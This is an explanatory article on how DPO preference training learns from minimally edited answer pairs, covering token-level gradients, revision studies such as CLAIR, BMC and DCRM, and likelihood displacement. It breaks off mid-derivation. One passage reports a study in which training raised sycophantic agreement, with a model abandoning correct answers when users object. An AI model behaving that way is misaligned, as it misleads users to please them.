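# Minimally edited rejected responses and token-level contrast in preference training

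## How a preference pair trains a model, token by token

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and train the model to favour answers like it. The two answers usually come from separate attempts at the prompt, so they differ almost everywhere, in wording, length and order as well as in quality. Some researchers instead make one answer by changing a few words of the other, so that the two differ in only one place. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from such pairs.

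### From next-token probabilities to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a number, a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

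$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $\pi$ the model.

A preference pair consists of a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to a prompt $x$. The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and uses a number $\beta$ to set how strongly training holds the model to it. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best model under that restraint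 gives each answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the best model's probability for the answer to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, makes the chance that a judge prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term drops out of that difference, and only log-ratios remain. An answer's log-ratio is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. Subtract the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen answer's and the result is the margin $M$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

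$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta M),\qquad M=R(y^+)-R(y^-)$$

where $R(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is an answer's log-ratio, $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A larger margin means a smaller loss. The gradient, which tells the optimizer how to move the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

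The optimizer steps against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ scales this push. At the start of training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so the margin is zero and the factor is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 20 lowers the factor to about 0.12. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little influence, and pairs that it ranks in the wrong order have the most.

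### One label, many tokens

Since an answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is its log-ratio, and so is the gradient. Writing $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio of a single token,

$$M=\sum_{t}\rho_t^{+}-\sum_{t}\rho_t^{-}$$

Every token of the chosen answer enters with a plus sign and every token of the rejected answer with a minus sign, and the same factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ multiplies all of their gradients. The label gives one bit of information about two whole texts, and nothing in the formula identifies which tokens account for the preference. *GAW-PO* (2026) accordingly classes DPO as a response-level objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that if a long chain of reasoning contains one mistake, DPO penalizes the entire output.

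The original DPO derivation treats a whole answer as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same loss by treating each token as an action, so each token's log-ratio can be read as that token's reward. The paper concludes that DPO can do some credit assignment, meaning that it can work out to some extent which tokens made one answer better than the other. This is possible even though every token in a pair shares the same scaling factor, because the size of the update also depends on the token's own gradient, which is close to zero when the model already considers the token almost certain. Over many pairs, a harmless word that appears about equally often on both sides is pushed in both directions, while a recurring mistake appears mostly on the rejected side and is mostly pushed down. It is not yet clear how much data this takes, or whether better-constructed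 pairs can reduce the amount.

### A minimally edited pair

A minimal edit changes a short span of an answer to make the answer better or worse, and leaves the rest as it was. Suppose the prompt is "A shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens, and 5 pens do not write. How many do?"

| | Shared prefix | Edited span | Shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4 boxes hold 4 × 12 = | **48** | pens. Removing 5 broken pens leaves 43 pens. |
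| Rejected | 4 boxes hold 4 × 12 = | **46** | pens. Removing 5 broken pens leaves 43 pens. |

If every word, number and symbol counts as one token (real tokenizers differ), each answer has 18 tokens: 7 in the shared prefix, 1 in the edited span and 10 in the shared suffix. The rejected answer still ends with the correct total, even though that total no longer follows from the line above it. If the editor had also changed the total to 41 to match the mistake, the answers would differ in two spans.

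The loss treats the shared prefix and the shared suffix differently. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive this in *TAB-PO* for records in JSON, a structured data format, where a right and a wrong record often differ in a single label. Up to the first difference, both answers have the same tokens in the same context, so their terms in the gradient are equal and cancel. After it, the tokens may match but the contexts do not, so the terms need not cancel. In the example, a model that can subtract should assign a high probability to 43 after the line with 48, and to 41 after the line with 46. The token "43" therefore has a different probability in each answer, and a different gradient. The two answers share the text at 10 of the 11 positions that can still contribute to the gradient.

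Some methods shorten the suffix. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, compare a single step of a solution with its edited version and take the earlier steps as given. In the pens example, only "pens" and the full stop would then follow the edited number.

### Damaging a good answer, repairing a flawed one

An editor can create the same preference pair by damaging a correct answer or by repairing a flawed one. Suppose the model in training solved the problem correctly and the editor changed 48 to 46 to make the rejected response. If the model had instead written 46 and the editor had corrected it to make the chosen response, the pair would be identical, and DPO would compute the same update from it. Over a whole dataset, though, the two procedures yield different kinds of pairs. Damaging answers fills the rejected side with mistakes that an editor thought of, while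 repairing them fills the chosen side with an editor's corrections.

An answer is usually called on-policy if the model in training wrote it, and off-policy if a person or another model did. When an editor damages the model's own correct solution, only the chosen side is fully on-policy, and when an editor repairs the model's own flawed answer, only the rejected side is. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. This definition is more useful for edited text, which has two authors, but the threshold is hard to take literally for a whole answer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. It makes more sense to ask how improbable the edited tokens are in context.

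Yang and colleagues, who study models that describe images, see problems both with inserting errors to make rejected answers and with correcting errors to make chosen ones. Inserted errors do not come from the model, so training lowers the probability of mistakes it may never have made and does not address the ones it does make. Corrections come from outside the model too, so the chosen answer may be one it would almost never produce. The penalty for departing from the reference model then makes that answer hard to learn, because the penalty for giving an answer substantial probability grows without limit as the reference model's probability for it approaches zero. In DPO, a single update can also raise a very improbable answer's log-ratio a great deal, which drives the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ toward zero while the answer is still too improbable for the model ever to write. Yang and colleagues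 therefore fine-tune the model on the corrected answers before running DPO. The problem with corrections should be milder when the correction is very small, because most of the tokens are the model's own.

Theory gives some support to the complaint about inserted errors. *Differential Information Distribution* asks what the ideal rejected answers would be if the chosen ones came from the reference model itself, as they do when an editor damages the model's own good work. According to *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), the rejected answers should follow

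$$\pi_l(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)^{\beta}$$

where $q(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi^*(y)$ and $\pi^*$ is the model one hopes to end up with. The formula favours answers that the present model gives more often than the target model would, in other words its own characteristic mistakes. Two of the methods above try to get close to this. Xu and colleagues have the same model that solved the problem edit each step of its correct solution, changing around ten tokens by replacing, swapping or deleting, and they took their list of error types from solutions that models had actually written. (A model that inserts an error on request is still not making the error it would have made unprompted.) Fodeh and colleagues count which labels their model confuses on held-out data and draw the wrong labels in proportion to those counts. That accounts for 60% of their pairs; the rest follow ambiguities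 that human experts had identified.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) find in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected ones much less. In their analysis, DPO at its optimum multiplies the reference model's distribution by the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the reference and rejected distributions cancel. Only the distribution of chosen answers remains, so DPO amounts to imitating whoever wrote them. By that reasoning, a pair made by repairing the model's own answer mostly teaches the model to write like the editor. But the derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, and in a minimally edited pair one is a near-copy of the other, so the result is only suggestive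 here.

On-policy text is not always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for another model, Zephyr.

### Who makes the edit

The edits come from a person, a model, or a model acting on a person's marks. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators corrected a model's answers to 1,400 prompts about images, rewriting the segments that did not match the picture. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. When an answer has several edits, the two responses also share the text between them, but that text comes after the first difference, so its terms need not cancel.

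In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write an answer, then instructed the stronger GPT-4-turbo to revise it for clarity, correctness and engagement. They call this procedure CLAIR. The stronger model can add knowledge that the smaller one lacks, which makes it harder to tell whether any gain comes from the closeness of the pair or the quality of the new text, so they also built a comparison set in which the stronger model wrote the chosen answer from scratch.

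*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses the mixed arrangement, in which a person marks the faults and the model writes the replacements. Annotators highlighted the spans they disliked and said why. The model that had written the answer then rewrote those spans one at a time, from left to right, sometimes changing words outside the highlighted span to keep the sentence coherent. Each version formed a pair with the version before it, which gave 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers. Because the model writes the replacements, the chosen response stays close to what it could have written by itself, which should ease the off-policy problem, and a person does not have to compose the correction.

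### How close is close?

Researchers mostly use two measures. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. One can count it in tokens or in characters, and for the pens it is 1 either way. Jaccard similarity takes the set of distinct tokens in each answer and divides the number they have in common by the number that appear in at least one of them:

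$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Each answer about the pens has 14 distinct tokens, and the two share 13, so their Jaccard similarity is 13/15, or about 0.87. Jaccard similarity ignores order because it compares sets. Changing "50 − 42" to "42 − 50" makes the calculation wrong and gives an edit distance of 2 tokens, but the similarity between the two versions is still exactly 1. Edit distance, however, grows with length, so two short answers with nothing in common can have a smaller edit distance than two long ones that are almost identical.

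Both weaknesses matter when reading published figures. The CLAIR pairs have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.43 and an average edit distance of 1,108 characters. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both answers independently and a judge picked the winner, the averages are 0.39 and 1,258. Pairs of answers from other models have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.18, yet their edit distance of 1,203 characters is smaller than that of the independent Llama pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their revisions minimal, which is true relative to the alternatives, but a change of 1,108 characters is a rewrite along the same outline and much larger than changing 48 to 46. For ordinary pairs, Huang and Goyal (2025) report in *DCRM* average distances of 427 tokens when both answers come from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 542 tokens when they come from two different models.

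Edit distance also serves as a filter. Xu and colleagues keep an edited step only if its distance from the original falls below a threshold, and CH-Wang and colleagues discard and regenerate any chain of rewrites that fails a similar check.

### What is in dispute

*Differential Information Distribution* notes that some researchers want the widest possible gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, while others want the smallest possible difference. For minimally edited pairs, the question is whether making the two answers nearly identical is enough to direct the update to the tokens that matter.

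- D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that it helps, because two answers that differ in few respects leave few irrelevant differences for the label to credit by mistake.
- Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the reason for doubt: the loss fixes only the margin, and the more tokens two answers share, the more their probabilities tend to move together, so the good answer can become less likely while the margin grows (likelihood displacement).
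- Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, locate the trouble in the uniform sum over tokens, and on the strongest version of that view no pair, however close, can localize credit unless the loss itself gives tokens different weights or masks some of them out.

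## The view that small edits credit the right tokens

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues base their case for close pairs on three premises: pairs usually differ in many irrelevant ways, such as tone, layout and length; the loss does not separate irrelevant differences from relevant ones; and a model learns fewer wrong lessons from a pair with fewer differences. Good evidence now supports the first two. The third is harder to test because making two answers more similar usually changes their quality as well.

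### The argument from irrelevant differences

Huang and Goyal tried to measure how much of the difference between two answers is useful. They took 200 pairs from each of several datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to identify the three most prominent differences in each pair. A difference counted as desired if it concerned something the training was meant to improve, such as truthfulness, and the chosen answer was better in that respect. About 42% of the differences were desired when both answers came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 36% were when the chosen answer always came from one model and the rejected answer from another. These numbers are rough because a model did the counting, but most of the prominent differences seem either to be irrelevant to the training goal or to favour the rejected answer.

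The DPO loss has no term for whether a difference between two answers is relevant, and training can greatly amplify a consistent difference. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. The model wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it was making nearly every word a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the count barely changed, to 6.1. More headings were the goal of this experiment, but the loss would treat an unintended difference the same way.

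Huang and Goyal found the same effect by accident. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs in which Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote the chosen response and the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rejected one. Gemma decorates its answers more, and the trained model began to do the same. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. In a second trial, they paired human solutions to school maths problems with the model's own. The model learned to write more digits, often in nonsensical calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

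In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a trait that, unlike emoji use, nobody would find by reading the pairs. They measured how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no overt examples of the behaviour. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model switches 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when their labels were swapped. Six other losses that contrast two kinds of answer had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while training the model to imitate the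 chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase.

An irrelevant difference does lasting harm only if it is consistent; otherwise more data will average it out. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for the consistent kind. Let $f$ be a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points, and let $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ be the chance of guessing the chosen answer from $f$ alone, with a coin toss when both answers have the feature or neither does. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, independently, and the two show the feature at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$. Then

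$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

The proof adds up the cases. If the chosen side has the feature more often, the guess is right whenever only the chosen answer has it, which happens with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$, and right half the time when the answers match. With bullet points in 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, a guesser who looks at nothing else is right 75% of the time, and more data from the same two models doesn't change that. The bias can also exist when the overall rates are equal. One model might use numbered steps more often than the other in maths and less often in conversation, so the gaps cancel over the whole dataset, but a model in training can still recognize a maths prompt and learn a separate shortcut for each kind of question.

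Edited pairs break the formula's assumption that the answers are independent, and this is where the third premise gets its force. Without that assumption, the same definition gives

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|P(\text{only chosen has }f)-P(\text{only rejected has }f)\big|$$

The feature $f$ now helps predict the label only in pairs where the edit adds or removes it. If edits do so in 4% of pairs, $f$ predicts the label correctly at most 52% of the time, however distinctive the style of the model that wrote the original answer. Changing 48 to 46 in the pens example leaves the layout, the tone and nearly everything else unchanged. A small edit should therefore also hold constant the biases that nobody has noticed, which a filter for length or emojis would miss.

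The differences between chosen and rejected answers still reflect the editor's habits. If one editor makes every correction and tends to add a friendly closing line, that line appears only in chosen answers and so predicts the label perfectly. Very short edits leave less room for such habits.

*Di3PO* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image generators. Researchers often make an image pair from two random seeds, so the background and lighting change along with the feature of interest. *Di3PO* instead produces pairs that match everywhere except in the target region, such as the lettering on a sign.

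### CLAIR and the "Stronger Preferred" control

The best-known test on language models is CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and made four sets of pairs from them to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- **CLAIR:** Llama's answer is rejected, and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it is chosen.
- **On-policy judge:** Llama writes both answers, and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one.
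- **Off-policy judge:** other models wrote both answers, and UltraFeedback already contains the verdicts. About 80% of the chosen answers come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **Stronger Preferred:** Llama's answer is rejected, and an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch is chosen.

Stronger Preferred is the control. Its chosen answers come from GPT-4-turbo, as CLAIR's do, but they don't have to be similar to the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers have a Jaccard similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.43 for CLAIR, and an edit distance of 1,607 characters, compared with 1,108.

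The researchers trained Llama on each set with each of several losses, making 18 passes over the data. After every pass, they tested it on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before this training. The table gives the gain in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints.

| Pairs | Plain DPO | Best loss that uses both answers | Imitating chosen answers only |
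|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 | 7.65 | 0.95 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 | 4.65 | 0.65 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 | 2.70 | −1.95 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.20 | 2.45 |

CLAIR's 7.65-point gain closes 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. The Stronger Preferred control addresses much of the objection that Llama simply learned from a stronger model's better answers. When Llama was trained only to imitate the chosen answers, it did better with the Stronger Preferred set. But CLAIR did better under all four losses that also used the rejected answers, by 3.35 to 9.35 points, so its advantage must come from how the answers were paired. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers changed in much the same way during training on either set, so the most likely explanation is the content of the differences within each pair.

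The comparison with on-policy judged pairs is much weaker evidence. Those pairs are almost as close as CLAIR's, so a 12% reduction in edit distance would have to explain a lead of three points. Better chosen answers are a more natural explanation. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen answers can matter a lot. When they always used the worst available answers as the rejected ones and improved the chosen answers from low quality to the best available, the win rate on AlpacaEval (in the version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers) rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always used the best answers as the chosen ones and varied the quality of the rejected answers, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. These experiments did not control for closeness, so they are not evidence against close pairs, but they do mean that a gain from revised answers can't be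 attributed to closeness without a control like Stronger Preferred.

CLAIR's lead over judged pairs also depends on the loss and the benchmark. With plain DPO, CLAIR gained only 0.55 points, while the judged pairs gained 4.00. Its 7.65-point gain came from APO-zero, a loss designed to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, CLAIR's best result was only 0.6 points above that of the on-policy judged pairs, and the judged pairs did better on AlpacaEval. CLAIR's advantage over Stronger Preferred is more consistent, remaining on the later version of MixEval-Hard under three of the four losses.

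In the published example, the revision does more than correct the error. A user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants, and Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrects the count but also adds a passage about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Both changes get equal credit from the preference label. Because GPT-4-turbo made every revision, its writing tendencies always appeared in the chosen response, as in the fixed pairing that Curci and colleagues analyse, though small edits leave less room for them. Models trained on CLAIR with DPO wrote answers 966 characters longer than before, against 341 for on-policy judged pairs, as one would expect if the reviser tends to add text. With APO-zero the difference nearly disappears, at 520 characters against 484. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues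 acknowledge that the best amount of revision is unknown, and they propose making versions of the dataset with progressively heavier edits.

### Using the chosen answer as a guide

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing pairs. Its method, BMC, gives GPT-4 both answers and instructs it to change the rejected one only where it falls short, using the chosen answer as a guide. The edited version then replaces the chosen answer. This partly meets the objection about a stronger reviser, since the content of the improvement was already in the dataset. In the question-answering and maths experiments, the chosen answer was the reference solution, so the edited version could hardly be more correct than the answer it replaced.

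BMC also changes the loss, giving extra weight to tokens that differ between the two answers. Jiang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The first two columns below give average accuracy for Llama-2-7B, and the third gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
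| DPO, edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Weighted loss, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Weighted loss, edited pairs | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

On all three measures, editing the pairs helps more than weighting the tokens does, and plain DPO is enough to get the benefit. The AlpacaEval gain, however, appears only after the length correction. The model trained on edited pairs wrote answers about a quarter shorter, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%. It also did slightly worse on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark (16.8% against 17.6%). Winning about as often with shorter answers still supports the argument from irrelevant differences, because verbosity is one of the irrelevant things a model can learn from ordinary pairs.

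Further ablations kept the weighted loss and varied the editing. Replacing GPT-4 with the open Llama-3-70B-Instruct lowered the scores only slightly (to 64.6, 49.4 and 21.8 on the same three measures), although that model is still far larger than the ones being trained. Editing without the chosen answer as a guide lowered the AlpacaEval score more, to 19.8. Having GPT-4 instead damage the chosen answer to resemble the rejected one gave 64.6, 48.7 and 18.9. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models trained to write well are bad at imitating real mistakes. Their similarity measurements are consistent with this, since the improved answers were closer to the originals they were meant to match (0.88) than the damaged answers were to theirs (0.73). Editing the first 20% of the pairs produced the largest gain, and editing more than 80% added almost nothing.

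Shared text alone is not enough. In one comparison, the model wrote the rejected answer by continuing the opening of the chosen answer, so the two shared a long prefix and then diverged. Plain DPO did slightly worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones, scoring 60.9, 47.8 and 15.2. This would be expected under the argument, since the prefix cancels in the gradient and the rest of the two answers can differ as much as in an ordinary pair.

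Results from ordinary pairs sorted by closeness are harder to reconcile with the view. Jiang and colleagues divided 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance relative to length, and trained a separate model on each group with DPO. The closest group, at a distance of 0.57, produced the worst model, with a win rate of 7.7%. The rate peaked at 10.5% for a distance of 0.73 and fell back to 7.9% at 0.95. Yet when GPT-4 edited the closest group, reducing its distance to 0.45, the win rate rose to 10.8%. This is probably because two independent answers that happen to be close are often about equally good, which makes the label nearly arbitrary, while an editor can reduce the distance and keep a gap in quality. Over the first four edited groups, however, the win rate climbs from 10.8% to 14.3% as the distance grows from 0.45 to 0.61, so closer is not always better. These edits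 are also large, changing around half of the text.

### Useful difference per unit of distance

If closeness helps only when a gap in quality survives, one could score a pair by the ratio of the two. Huang and Goyal's *DCRM*, short for distance-calibrated reward margin, does this:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's under a separate reward model, and it stands for the wanted differences. The denominator stands for all differences, wanted or not. In it, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 prevents division by zero.

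Huang and Goyal trained three small models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the resulting improvement. The correlation was 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations. On AlpacaEval, each part of the formula correlated more weakly with improvement than DCRM did, at −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the probability gap and 0.43 for the reward margin. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation. The source of the pairs is also an obvious confounder, because pairs from a single model, especially the model being trained, have the highest DCRM and may work well for other reasons.

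Their selection method gets around this. For each prompt they take a pool of $N$ answers, usually five, score every possible pairing (about $N^2$ of them) and keep the pair with the highest DCRM. The usual procedure keeps the pair with the largest reward margin. Both procedures choose from the same answers, and nobody edits anything, so a stronger reviser cannot explain a difference in results. With one model's answers on each side of the pair, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

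| Model in training | Largest reward margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 24.4 | 26.1 |

When each model trained on its own answers, switching to DCRM produced gains of 0.05, 2.0 and 1.1 points. This is probably the cleanest evidence that closeness helps at a given level of quality, and the effect is small. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the effect may not involve edit distance at all, since leaving $e_\Delta$ out of the formula raised the win rate from 22.4% to 24.0%, though the Arena-Hard score fell. Leaving out the reward margin, which amounts to choosing the closest pair regardless of quality, cut the win rate to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. Huang and Goyal comment that choosing such pairs removes useful differences along with the noise.

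These results are weak evidence for applying the formula to edits of a few tokens, because the pairs it selected for these models still differed by roughly 200 to 460 tokens. For a pair with typical values from the Llama-2 data, a reward margin of 0.028 and a total distance of about 460, the formula gives 0.000015. A trivial one-word edit with a margin of 0.001 and a probability gap of 1 would score more than five times as high, because the denominator shrinks to 3. Selecting pairs by DCRM alone would therefore fill a dataset with edits that barely matter.

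### Pairs that work without being close

The experiments with CLAIR and BMC date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Since then, some of the strongest results have come from training on pairs that were not designed to be similar. Geng and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to write every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version to write every rejected one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model that was already at least as good as either. Across 11 benchmarks, it matched Tülu 3, an open model from the same starting point whose training data relied on far larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. This shows that a model can learn a great deal from pairs full of irrelevant differences. In their analysis, the chosen answers need only be roughly as good as those of the model being trained, and beyond that the size of the quality gap matters most. That is hard to reconcile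 with the finding by Pan and colleagues that the gap adds little once the quality of the chosen answers is fixed.

*Olmo 3* (2025) builds on that finding and reports that "high contrast" between the answers is critical for DPO, citing both Geng and colleagues and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues in support. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mean nearly the opposite by contrast. They want the two answers to have few differences of any kind, whereas the OLMo developers deliberately made the rejected answers worse, which increases the numerator of DCRM and does nothing to limit the denominator. The new pairs clearly outperformed the previous generation's data.

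*AIR* (2025) also provides evidence against pairing similar answers. With the distribution of quality gaps held equal, pairing one of the model's own answers with answers from other models beat pairs of its own answers by 2.56 points, and answers from different models are usually further apart. Huang and Goyal got the opposite ranking, but their mixed pairs contained no answers from the model in training, so the results may reflect the value of on-policy text more than how far apart the answers are.

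Curci and colleagues tested the recipe of Geng and colleagues more widely in October 2026, and it did much worse. For OLMo2-1B, a dataset with answers from many models and a judge's labels raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. New answers to the same prompts, with a larger model always writing the chosen response and a smaller one from the same family always writing the rejected one, lowered it by 0.14 points on average over several such pairings. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as the two writers, about half of the six other models they trained got worse. They attribute the failure to stylistic habits that reveal which response is the chosen one, as their formula predicts. This supports the first two premises of the argument for minimal edits, and it weakens the argument that irrelevant differences can be ignored because a quality gap will outweigh them.

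But their remedy is to pool answers from more generators, so that a habit such as using bullet points appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, and stops predicting the label. Doing this without any judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested. It also takes less work than editing every answer, and it does not leave one editor's habits on one side of every pair. Unlike a minimal edit, which removes the irrelevant difference from each pair, pooling leaves the difference in place and relies on it cancelling out across the dataset.

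Pooling answers from many models cannot cancel out a habit that correlates with quality. If better models also write longer answers, a judge who looks only at quality will still choose the longer answer more often, as Curci and colleagues acknowledge. The same may be true of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3. Half of its preference pairs came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and training on that half alone still raised the rate of sycophantic agreement, though by less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models write better answers and also defer to users more readily. An editor who corrected only the content of an answer could in principle separate quality from habit, but both groups compared sources of separately written answers, so their experiments do not show whether editing would work better than pooling.

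## The view that small edits lower the probability of shared text

Yuan and colleagues think small edits can cause problems through the text that the two answers share. The case for small edits treats this text as harmless, because identical text can't explain why one answer was preferred. But the shared words after the edit follow the right span in one answer and the wrong span in the other, and DPO pushes their probability up in the first and down in the second. If the downward push is stronger and also affects the good answer, training can make the good answer less likely.

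### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen answer doesn't have to become more probable for the loss to fall. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25, the margin grows by 20 and the loss falls, but the model becomes about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss on a dataset and the average log-probability of its chosen answers.

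Probabilities sum to one, so other answers must gain what the chosen answer loses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They found both kinds in a very small experiment, where each run trained a model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts. The displacement was benign because other spellings of "yes" gained. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained included "Yes", the opposite answer.

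Displacement also occurs with ordinary pairs of longer answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on pairs of summaries, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall together. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on test data and names the similarity of the two answers as an important cause.

### How the rejected answer's gradient changes the chosen answer

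Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g^-$ for that of the rejected answer. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss, with step size $\eta$, changes the parameters by $C(g^+-g^-)$, where $C=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$. For a small step, the change in any quantity is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters. This gives

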